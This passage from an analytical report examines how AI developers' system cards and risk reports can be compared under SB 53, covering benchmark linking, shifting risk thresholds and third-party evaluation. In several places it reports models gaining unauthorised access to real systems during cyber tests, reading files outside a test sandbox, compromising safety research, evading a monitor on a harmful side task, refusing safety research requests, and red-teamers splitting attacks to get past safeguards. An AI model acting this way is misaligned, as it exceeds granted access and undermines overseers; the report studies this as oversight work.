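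The scores for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 differ by 1.19 points. If their margins are similar to those for earlier models, this difference is too small to establish which is more capable overall. The 7-point rise from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 in three weeks could be a real improvement, but in its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says only that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 "on many evaluations". Some of the rise may come from another recalculation. To check, a researcher would need a score for Mythos 5.1 from the same calculation as the Opus 5.5 score.

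A single score also doesn't show where a model improved. A model that gets much better at programming and slightly worse at medicine can end up with the same score as one that hasn't changed. The mix of tests affects the ranking too. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 159 and Fable 5 scored 161 on Epoch AI's public index, while Opus 5 ranked slightly ahead of Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, on Anthropic's index. Outsiders can't easily resolve the difference because Anthropic's index relies on internal results.

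### Linking two tests through a shared model

Researchers can build a simpler link themselves if at least one model has taken both an old test and its replacement. Take an invented example with three models:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | Not tested |
| Model 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Model 3 | Not tested | 50% |

Adding percentage-point gains from different tests doesn't work. Model 2 scored 40 points higher than model 1 on test A, and model 3 scored 30 points higher than model 2 on test B. Adding these gains would give model 3 a 70-point lead over model 1 and an impossible score of 110% on test A.

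Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. The odds of success are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The calculation has three steps:

1. On test A, the log-odds rise from ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, a gain of 1.79 before rounding.
2. On test B, they rise from ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, a gain of 1.39.
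3. The total gain from model 1 to model 3 is 1.79 + 1.39 = 3.18.

A gain of 3.18 means the odds of success are 24 times as high. Model 3 would therefore score about 94% on test A, and model 1 would score about 4% on test B. A researcher could check the link by running either test.

The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same ability on the same scale, so a gain of 1 in log-odds on test A means the same improvement as a gain of 1 on test B. If the same improvement produces twice the log-odds gain on test B, the gain of 1.39 on test B equals only 0.69 on test A's scale. The total then falls to 2.48, and model 3's predicted score on test A falls to 89%. A researcher needs at least two models that took both tests to compare the scales, so model 2 alone isn't enough.

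Chance also makes the total gain uncertain. If each test had 100 independent questions, a rough 95% interval for the total gain would run from about 2.3 to 4.1. Each further link would add uncertainty, so an estimate from a chain of five tests could easily be too imprecise to use.

Anthropic's cards allow a real check of the main assumption. Three of its models have taken both FrontierBench 0.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0:

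| Model | FrontierBench 0.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 43% | 52.3% | +0.37 |
| Fable 5 | 33.7% | 42.0% | +0.35 |
| Sonnet 5 | 17% | 10.3% | −0.58 |

If FrontierBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0 shared a scale, the change in score from one to the other would be about the same for every model. Opus 5 and Fable 5 both scored somewhat higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by similar amounts, but Sonnet 5 scored lower. Opus 4.8's score of 18.7% on FrontierBench therefore converts to a predicted 25% or so on Terminal-Bench 4.0 using the results for Opus 5 and Fable 5, but only about 11% using those for Sonnet 5. Some of the disagreement may come from the setup, since Anthropic used a different harness for each test. A researcher with only one of these conversions would not have known how unreliable it was.

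Links also fail when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Fable 5 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and Fable 5.1 scored 97.5%. In log-odds, that one-point drop is as large as a drop from 63% to 50%, although a few unlucky answers could have caused it. Linking therefore works best if the developer runs the new test before models approach 100% on the old one.

### How greenhouse-gas inventories handle the same problem

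Countries that report their greenhouse-gas emissions every year also face changes in measurement. If a country adopts a better way to estimate methane from landfills, for example, its new figures may not match the old ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s 2006 guidelines for national inventories include a chapter on keeping such series consistent. The preferred solution is to recalculate the earlier years with the new method, much as Anthropic did when it reran older models on GDP.pdf.

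A country that lacks the data to recalculate its estimates for every year can use the overlap method, which relies on years that have both an old and a new estimate. The country divides the new estimate by the old one for each of those years, averages the ratios, and multiplies the remaining old estimates by that average.

The same method can adjust a score from the July version of OSWorld 2.0. Opus 5's score rose by a factor of 1.07 on the August version and Fable 5's by 1.10, an average of about 1.09. GPT-5.6 Sol has only a July score, 62.6%, and multiplying it by the average gives an estimate of 68% on the August version. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the new tasks would have raised the OpenAI model's score by the same factor as the Anthropic models' scores.

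Ratios suit emissions better than test scores because emissions have no fixed maximum. The same adjustment would turn a July score of 95% into an impossible 103%, so log-odds are safer for high scores.

The IPCC's conditions for using the method also apply to AI tests. Countries need at least one year of overlap, preferably more, and should not use the method if the old and new estimates follow inconsistent trends. FrontierBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0 appear to fail the second condition because of Sonnet 5's scores. A researcher should treat the switch between them as a series break and compare only models evaluated on the same test.

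Countries can often recalculate old emissions decades later if they have kept the underlying records. To redo an old model's evaluations, AI developers also need to keep that model running, along with any model that graded its answers.

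## Can risk findings be compared when thresholds and tests change?

Risk findings are harder to compare than benchmark scores, which count the tasks a model completed. A risk finding, such as a statement that a model falls short of the threshold for new biological weapons, is the developer's judgement of the evidence against a threshold it wrote itself. Findings in two reports can therefore differ because the model, the tests or the threshold changed, or because the developer judged similar evidence differently.

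Sometimes a finding clearly changes because the model has changed. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 on the same benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, so the newer model is almost certainly more resistant. Findings about catastrophic risk are rarely this easy to interpret.

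### From AI Safety Levels to CB-1 and CB-2

When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was using version 2.2 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). That version relied on AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, which are numbered sets of safeguards. If a model reached certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to apply a stronger set.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced new thresholds in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Two cover chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (new weapons) in later system cards. The old weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, as SB 53 does. Anthropic states in the policy that it addresses the Act's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks.

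Anthropic kept the term ASL but changed its meaning. In 2023 it applied to both models and safeguards, and from October 2024 only to safeguards. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses it only for safeguards already in place, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Anthropic's hub still describes Opus 5.5 as having "ASL-3 protections", which are safeguards Anthropic has applied, and CB-1 capabilities, which Anthropic thinks the model may have.

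The table uses the dates in Anthropic's list of versions. It leaves out CB-1, whose wording has not changed since version 3.0.

| Version | Effective | Threshold for the more serious weapons risk | Threshold for automated AI research | Main models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | Fully automates entry-level research work (lower of two thresholds) | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
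| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Significantly helps threat actors make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | None |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Unchanged | Doubles progress in AI capabilities, as distinct from researchers' productivity | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Substitutes for scarce world-leading specialists | Unchanged | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 |
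| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Unchanged | Progress must accelerate overall | Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

Although the wording of CB-1 is stable, a long run of CB-1 entries does not show whether the underlying ability is growing. Anthropic cannot easily say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, so it "conservatively" treats capable models as if they do. It may also spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

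The threshold for automated AI research changed more. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower threshold in version 2.2, but said that confidently ruling out that threshold was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It replaced the threshold two weeks later.

Under version 3.4, a model can cross the new threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods bring a ninefold "effective scaleup" in a normal year. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

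In July, Anthropic added that a large contribution from AI does not meet the threshold if overall progress stays constant or slows. In February, "below the threshold" meant that a model could not fully do a junior researcher's job. By September, it meant that a model could not replace the whole research staff and that overall progress had not doubled. A model could have passed the February threshold between those dates, and its card would still be correct in listing it as below the threshold in force at the time.

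### The new wording of CB-2

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, two days after version 3.3. The card shows the old and new definitions of CB-2 side by side, which makes the change clearer than most of the revisions Zhu studied.

| | Before 26 May | Since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps threat actors | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
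| Example of a team | Moderately resourced, with expert support | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic calls the change a "clarification" in the card, but writes in its list of policy updates that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to pass and that "clarification" is a poor description. He is right that it is harder in the most important respect. If a team of experts uses a model to finish a weapon in one year instead of three, the model has arguably given them significant help, as the old threshold required, but it has not substituted for a specialist they lacked, as the new one requires. The new threshold is not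 strictly harder, however, because it includes weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, which the old wording excluded.

Anthropic does not report repeating any earlier assessments under the new definition. It argues that its reasons for placing past models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. This is mostly convincing, since a model that cannot significantly help a team probably cannot replace the team's scarcest expert either. But the argument may not hold where the new definition sets a lower bar for harm.

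Findings from before 26 May probably still hold under the new CB-2 wording, but later findings do not establish how a model would have been assessed under the old wording, because a model may be unable to replace a world-leading specialist and still give significant help. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, which on Anthropic's scale means that it "saves expert meaningful time". No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Mythos 5.1 therefore seems to fall short of the new CB-2, but a reasonable assessor could place it above the old one.

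### OpenAI's levels and tiers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In the table, they appear next to the top two of the three tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

| Area | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Tier 2: almost identical |
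| | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with no human intervention | Tier 3: almost identical |
| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Tier 2: similar, but refers to uplift for small organisations |
| | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks | Tier 3: almost identical |
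| AI self-improvement and loss of control | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant | Tier 2: matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades detection |
| | Critical: fully automates AI research | Tier 3: surpasses top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out evasion |

A researcher can reasonably treat High as equivalent to Tier 2 for biological, chemical and cyber risks, as long as the dataset marks this as an inference from the wording. The scales do not match for loss of control, because a model could reach High by being an excellent research assistant without having any ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing beforehand.

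OpenAI does not decide the level from test results alone. It sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, then considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and makes a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. A rating of High can therefore mean either that OpenAI found the ability or that it could not rule it out.

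### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also change what a rule requires in practice by interpreting its wording. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach High for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had so broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework.

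OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the Preparedness Framework, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify in the safety report released with the model that a model needs the safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long stretches. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and internal expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure it.

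Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California's Attorney General's Office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

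The objection about timing is the most serious for someone using the reports as a record. OpenAI may always have intended the narrower rule, but it published its clarification in the same report that relied on it. A researcher who accepts the Midas Project's reading would record that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI had apparently not applied them, while one who accepts OpenAI's reading would record that the framework did not require them, even though the model and its test results are the same.

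The interpretation also affects how later reports can be read. If OpenAI applies the safeguards to a future model, the reason may be that the model is more autonomous or that OpenAI has changed its interpretation of the rule. A company that regards its statement as a clarification may not record it as a change to its framework, so researchers have to look for rule changes in the release reports as well as the frameworks.

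### A higher estimate of alignment risk

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that its models cause serious harm by behaving in ways the company did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the rating rose from "very low" to "low" and that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

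| Date in 2026 | Subject | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | No higher than for Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low, after the correction to the card's summary |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
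| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low |
| 14 August | All models covered by the Risk Report | Low |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| September and October | Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic ran the tests with cyber safeguards off, and a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access. Anthropic reported these cases on 30 July. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

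The earliest incident Anthropic reported dated from April, but the company did not begin reviewing the test transcripts until 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests that day. In the Opus 5 card, dated the next day, Anthropic still rated alignment risk as very low. Several earlier "very low" ratings also came after the first incidents but before Anthropic had found them.

Anthropic raised its risk rating in August because it had become less certain, so the higher rating does not mean that the models had become more dangerous. The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated very low in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's statement that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low.

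A chart of these labels would stay flat from February to July and then step up in August. But in its accompanying comments, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as riskier than earlier models in April, and Sonnet 5 as riskier than earlier Sonnets in June, without changing the label. A researcher who recorded only "low" and "very low" would miss these increases and could mistake the greater uncertainty in August for a sudden change in the models.

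Anthropic also changed its rating of the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In May, it judged that its safeguards made this risk "very low but not negligible". In September, it called the same category of risk "low, but still not negligible". The September card's summary explains the change in alignment risk but does not mention this one.

Outside reviewers can also judge the same evidence differently. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The rating may therefore have been right in February, even though some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist yet.

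### Findings inferred from other models

Anthropic tests its most capable models more thoroughly than the others. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. In a separate exercise, five PhD-level biologists worked with AI specialists on protecting crops from an engineered pathogen. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risks, because the model is not at the frontier. It had done the same for Opus 4.8 in May.

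Anthropic then filled the gaps by comparing these models with others:

| Model | Finding | Models behind the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Below CB-2 | Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Below CB-2 and the automated research threshold | Opus 5.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Below the automated research threshold | Opus 5.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Below CB-2 | Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 |

This is a sensible use of experts' time, because if a stronger model falls short of a threshold, a weaker one should too. But this holds only if the second model is weaker in every ability that matters for the threshold, and general capability is an imperfect guide to that.

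Opus 4.8's test results show how difficult comparison can be. It scored below Mythos Preview on most of the automated biology tests, with two exceptions. One was a test of whether a model could design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA. The grading software passed Opus 4.8 on seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview on none. Anthropic attributes the zero mainly to the software wrongly penalising a reasonable approach, and it does not use this test to decide whether models cross its thresholds.

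Opus 4.8 also did better at predicting the properties of RNA sequences overall, though it did worse among the best 5% of sequences. Anthropic's explanations are plausible, but they make the inference depend on judgements about which results to count. Anthropic had also judged Mythos Preview under the old wording of CB-2, so the finding for Opus 4.8 relies on Anthropic's argument that the old result still holds.

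Comparisons between models can be inconsistent. In its table for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic estimates that the model's ability to help develop new weapons is similar to or below that of Opus 5. In the table for Haiku 5.5, it describes Haiku as "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5. Anthropic does not explain the difference in either table.

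Inferred findings also depend on the assessment they were inferred from. If Anthropic overlooked a dangerous ability in Opus 5.5, its conclusions about Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 could be wrong too. Three reports that each place a model below a threshold would look like three pieces of evidence, though much of the support would come from one assessment.

### Changes in the tests themselves

Even when Anthropic repeats a biology test, it may change how the test works or how it interprets the result. By September it had updated the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. The update therefore reversed their ranking, even though the models had not changed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful,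 which seems reasonable because all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221.

Anthropic also changed its definition of a worrying result on the DNA screening test. In May, the "high concern" level applied if a model could evade every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September, it had to evade every method for all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for one pathogen. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts the results indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

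In May, Anthropic added two measures to the RNA test because they distinguished better between recent models, and the models rank differently on them than on the original measures. The human participants have no scores on the new measures, so researchers can compare models with people only on the original ones. Even an unchanged test can become less reliable for predicting how newer models act in ordinary use, because models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently.

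### What can still be compared

Raw results on a repeated test survive a change in the threshold. Anthropic's two long virology tasks measure how well a model can plan the steps involved in obtaining, designing and producing a virus. Rewording CB-2 had no effect on these scores:

| Model | Card | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | May, for comparison | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 0.77 | 0.89 |
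| Mythos 5.1 | September | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on both tasks. Mythos 5.1 did not score clearly higher than Mythos Preview, although it is newer and generally more capable. This is weak evidence that the ability stopped growing, because scores on the second task were already close to the maximum of 1.

The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic took several such scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual safety training. It did so because refusals had lowered the results. For Opus 4.8, it generally tested the final version with safeguards.

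Rankings of models from the same developer can also remain valid, provided the developer judged them under the same version of the threshold. Direct comparisons are the most reliable. Biology experts who had worked with both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model's help as equal or lower. Anthropic also tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. In a version where the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. That difference does not depend on whether Anthropic calls the overall risk low or very low.

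The CB-2 findings from late May to September can also be compared because they share one definition. All the models fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic's confidence in that conclusion varied. In June it called the conclusion much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and in September it still had "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1. A table that listed every model only as "below CB-2" would omit these differences.

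### Levels at different companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's scales match most closely on help with known biological and chemical weapons, where OpenAI's High (or Tier 2) resembles Anthropic's CB-1, though even these two definitions differ.

| | OpenAI: High or Tier 2 | Anthropic: CB-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree |
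| How much help | Meaningful | Significant |
| What they can do | Create known threats | Create or obtain weapons, and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | The best AI models of 2023, in Anthropic's assessments |

The point of comparison could change the result. If a model helps a novice exactly as much as the best 2023 model did, it provides some extra help by OpenAI's measure and none by Anthropic's. The companies also use different tests and decide for themselves how to treat uncertain results. A model at High and a model at CB-1 could therefore have quite different abilities.

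The other levels match less well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold comparable to OpenAI's High. Both companies use the label "Tier 2", but Anthropic has one for harmful manipulation, a risk for which OpenAI has no numbered tier. For new biological weapons, OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous threat, while Anthropic's CB-2 applies if a model can substitute for an expert a team lacks. A model could therefore reach Critical but remain below CB-2.

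## Do the reports show how far third parties were involved?

Developers judge their models against thresholds they set themselves, so readers have good reason to ask who else examined the evidence. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It does not require the developer to involve any, so a company that did all its testing alone could meet this requirement by saying so.

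AGORA's copy of the Act does not define "third-party evaluator", "involved" or "extent". A contractor paid by the developer and a government laboratory could both count as evaluators. "Extent" could mean the number of organisations, the hours they worked or the access they had. The item on evaluators follows those on catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, so it most naturally refers to those assessments alone. A company could probably comply without reporting an outside test of political bias.

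Large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a commitment that is hard to break because of the word "may". This input may include independent evaluations, attempts to break safeguards and opinions for the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may also rely on public research, so reading a published paper could count as external input.

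Anthropic's wording is firmer in places. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it engages external evaluators as part of its compliance framework and that their input contributes to its risk findings and launch decisions. It also says that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. That sentence alone might satisfy the Act, though the card gives much more detail.

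### Four kinds of involvement

Outside bodies can contribute to a report in at least four ways, and a researcher should record them separately.

| Role | What the outside body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Tests the model itself | Trajectory Labs tried to get past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards |
| Supplying a test | Designs a test that the developer runs | SecureBio helped create the virology questions that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 |
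| Advising | Gives expert opinion or feedback | The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told Anthropic that its models were refusing to help with safety research |
| Reviewing conclusions | Judges whether the evidence supports the developer's finding | METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report |

When a third party supplies a test, the developer doesn't write it but still chooses the settings and can decide what the score means. A third party that runs the test controls more of the process. Only a review of the conclusions directly addresses whether a model is below a threshold.

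Advice is the easiest of the four to miss, although it can change the model. UK AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had refused some of its requests for help with research. Anthropic reproduced the problem, built a test for it and found that refusals fell from around 60% for the earlier models to 14% for Opus 4.6. A researcher who counted only outside test results would miss this contribution.

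Organisations can also have different roles in the same test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, created a prompt-injection benchmark with UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and model developers, but Gray Swan runs it, according to the September card. Haiku 5.5's score should therefore be recorded as coming from a test that Gray Swan ran and the two institutes helped create. Anthropic mentions both government bodies when it gives the score, so a hasty reader might wrongly record that two governments had tested the model.

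### Who did what for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

The September card has enough detail to complete most of a third-party record. The table lists the main outside contributions to the card's assessments of weapons, cyber risk and automated research, along with one incident from other testing.

| Outside body | Role and subject | Access or amount of work | Payment or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Ran tests and analysed Anthropic's evidence on automated AI research | 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible | Not stated with the results |
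| Trajectory Labs | Ran tests of cyber safeguards | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | Contracted |
| 10a Labs | Ran tests of cyber safeguards | Over 6,700 prompts | Contracted |
| Gray Swan | Ran its own tests of cyber safeguards | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | Not stated with the results |
| Frontier Design Group | Ran a biology exercise with Anthropic | 16 hours, mostly on an earlier version without the usual safety training | Not stated with the results |
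| SecureBio | Supplied tests on known biological weapons, some with other organisations | Anthropic ran the tests | Not stated with the results |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Supplied tests on new biological weapons | Anthropic ran the tests | Described as a partner |
| Unnamed partner | Ran an evaluation in which the model read files outside its test environment | Thousands of trials | Not stated |

Anthropic presents METR's work under the heading "External testing", but METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran three tests of its own. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although the model did very well on one test of speeding up AI training.

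Anthropic's summary accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, but METR stated that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". A researcher should therefore record that METR ran tests and analysed evidence in September, not that it approved Anthropic's threshold finding. METR's review of the February Risk Report should be recorded separately, because in that review METR did assess Anthropic's conclusion.

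The card quotes METR's findings at length, so readers can compare them with Anthropic's summary. Readers get Trajectory Labs' results only through Anthropic's account. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one involved permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked harmless, which Anthropic's policy also allows. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied critical steps.

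Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1's help. This may be right, but it is Anthropic's interpretation of a contractor's evidence. A record that gave only "external testing: no universal jailbreak found" would omit the ten sessions and the fact that Anthropic interpreted them.

### Changes from one release to the next

The table gives a rough count, for four of Anthropic's 2026 cards, of the outside organisations that tested for alignment problems. It counts only those named in section headings as testers of the model's general behaviour, so it leaves out organisations that appear only in the text or in other parts of a card.

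| Card | Outside bodies named in these headings | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Andon Labs | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, April | Andon Labs | 1 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | UK AISI, Andon Labs | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | None | 0 |

The February names come from the table of contents of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's April card also has a section called "Other external testing", so the count of one is a minimum.

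The most striking change is in how Anthropic's reports cover UK AISI's work. Anthropic's June card has four sections on it, covering cyber capabilities, the strength of safeguards, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. In July, Anthropic reported that the institute had tested Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The September card has no section on testing by UK AISI.

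Outside involvement in general had not collapsed by September, since METR and several security companies still took part. Some of the other names may be missing for ordinary reasons. Andon Labs tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, and the September card's contents list no longer includes that test. The card's headings do not show whether UK AISI stopped testing, tested without publishing or had not finished.

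Counts also depend on which part of a card a researcher reads. The June summary names METR, whose findings agreed with Anthropic's, and Gray Swan, on whose benchmark Mythos 5 got the best result yet. It does not name UK AISI, although the card has more sections on the institute's work than on any other outside tester's.

That omission matters because some of the institute's results were unfavourable. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which summarises a review by a Norwegian research centre, highlights UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers argue that Anthropic reported this kind of regression quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic did disclose the finding in the card, but a dataset built from the summary would omit both the result and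 the institute.

### OpenAI and the value of separate publication

Evaluators can also publish their own results, which researchers can use to check a developer's account. bayesiansapien's *UK AISI* (2026), a news summary dated 1 May, reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it to be the second model, after Anthropic's Mythos, to complete a full simulated network attack by itself. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 about a week earlier.

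A researcher can therefore record that UK AISI ran a cyber test, regardless of what OpenAI's own card contains. The summary omits other details, including whether the institute tested the model before release and what access it had. The feedback from OpenAI's nearly 200 early-access partners is closer to advice than to a test of catastrophic risk. Counting these partners as evaluators would make GPT-5.5 look like the most thoroughly evaluated model of the year.

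OpenAI's earlier, disputed finding on GPT-5.3-Codex relied partly on internal judgement. Comparing it with this government test does not establish that outsiders became more involved between the two releases, because the finding concerns autonomy and the test concerns cyberattacks.

### Why silence is ambiguous

If a report lists no outside evaluator, there may have been none, one may have taken part under a confidentiality agreement, or the developer may have left the information out. Anthropic's documents include examples that help distinguish these cases.

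| What the reader finds | How to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that nobody filled a role | None | Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological risks, without human experts |
| A statement that the developer is withholding something | Withheld | Anthropic mentions two observations by outside partners but does not describe them |
| A name in one document but not in another | Involved, omitted here | The hub's table for Mythos 5 mentions no third party, but the card has four sections on UK AISI's work |
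| No information about a particular model | Unknown | Anthropic lists CAISI among the bodies it has worked with, but neither the June nor the September card has a section on its tests |

Only the first case justifies recording a zero, and only for one role. Haiku 5.5's automated tests could still include some that outsiders supplied, as Mythos 5.1's did.

The second example came to light in an unusual way. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal messages and asked it to check a draft of the September card's alignment section. The model's review, which Anthropic published, noted that staff had grouped the file-reading incident with two similar observations that the draft did not describe individually. Anthropic replied in the card that it needed third-party approval to describe them and considered neither as concerning as the incident it had reported. Without this exchange, readers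 would probably not have known that anything was missing. (Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model, so its review should not count as third-party involvement.)

Some omissions are mistakes. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic added a credit to the Center for AI Safety for contributing to a virology test. A researcher who had saved only the first version would have missed one of the test's suppliers.

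### Reasons for disclosing little

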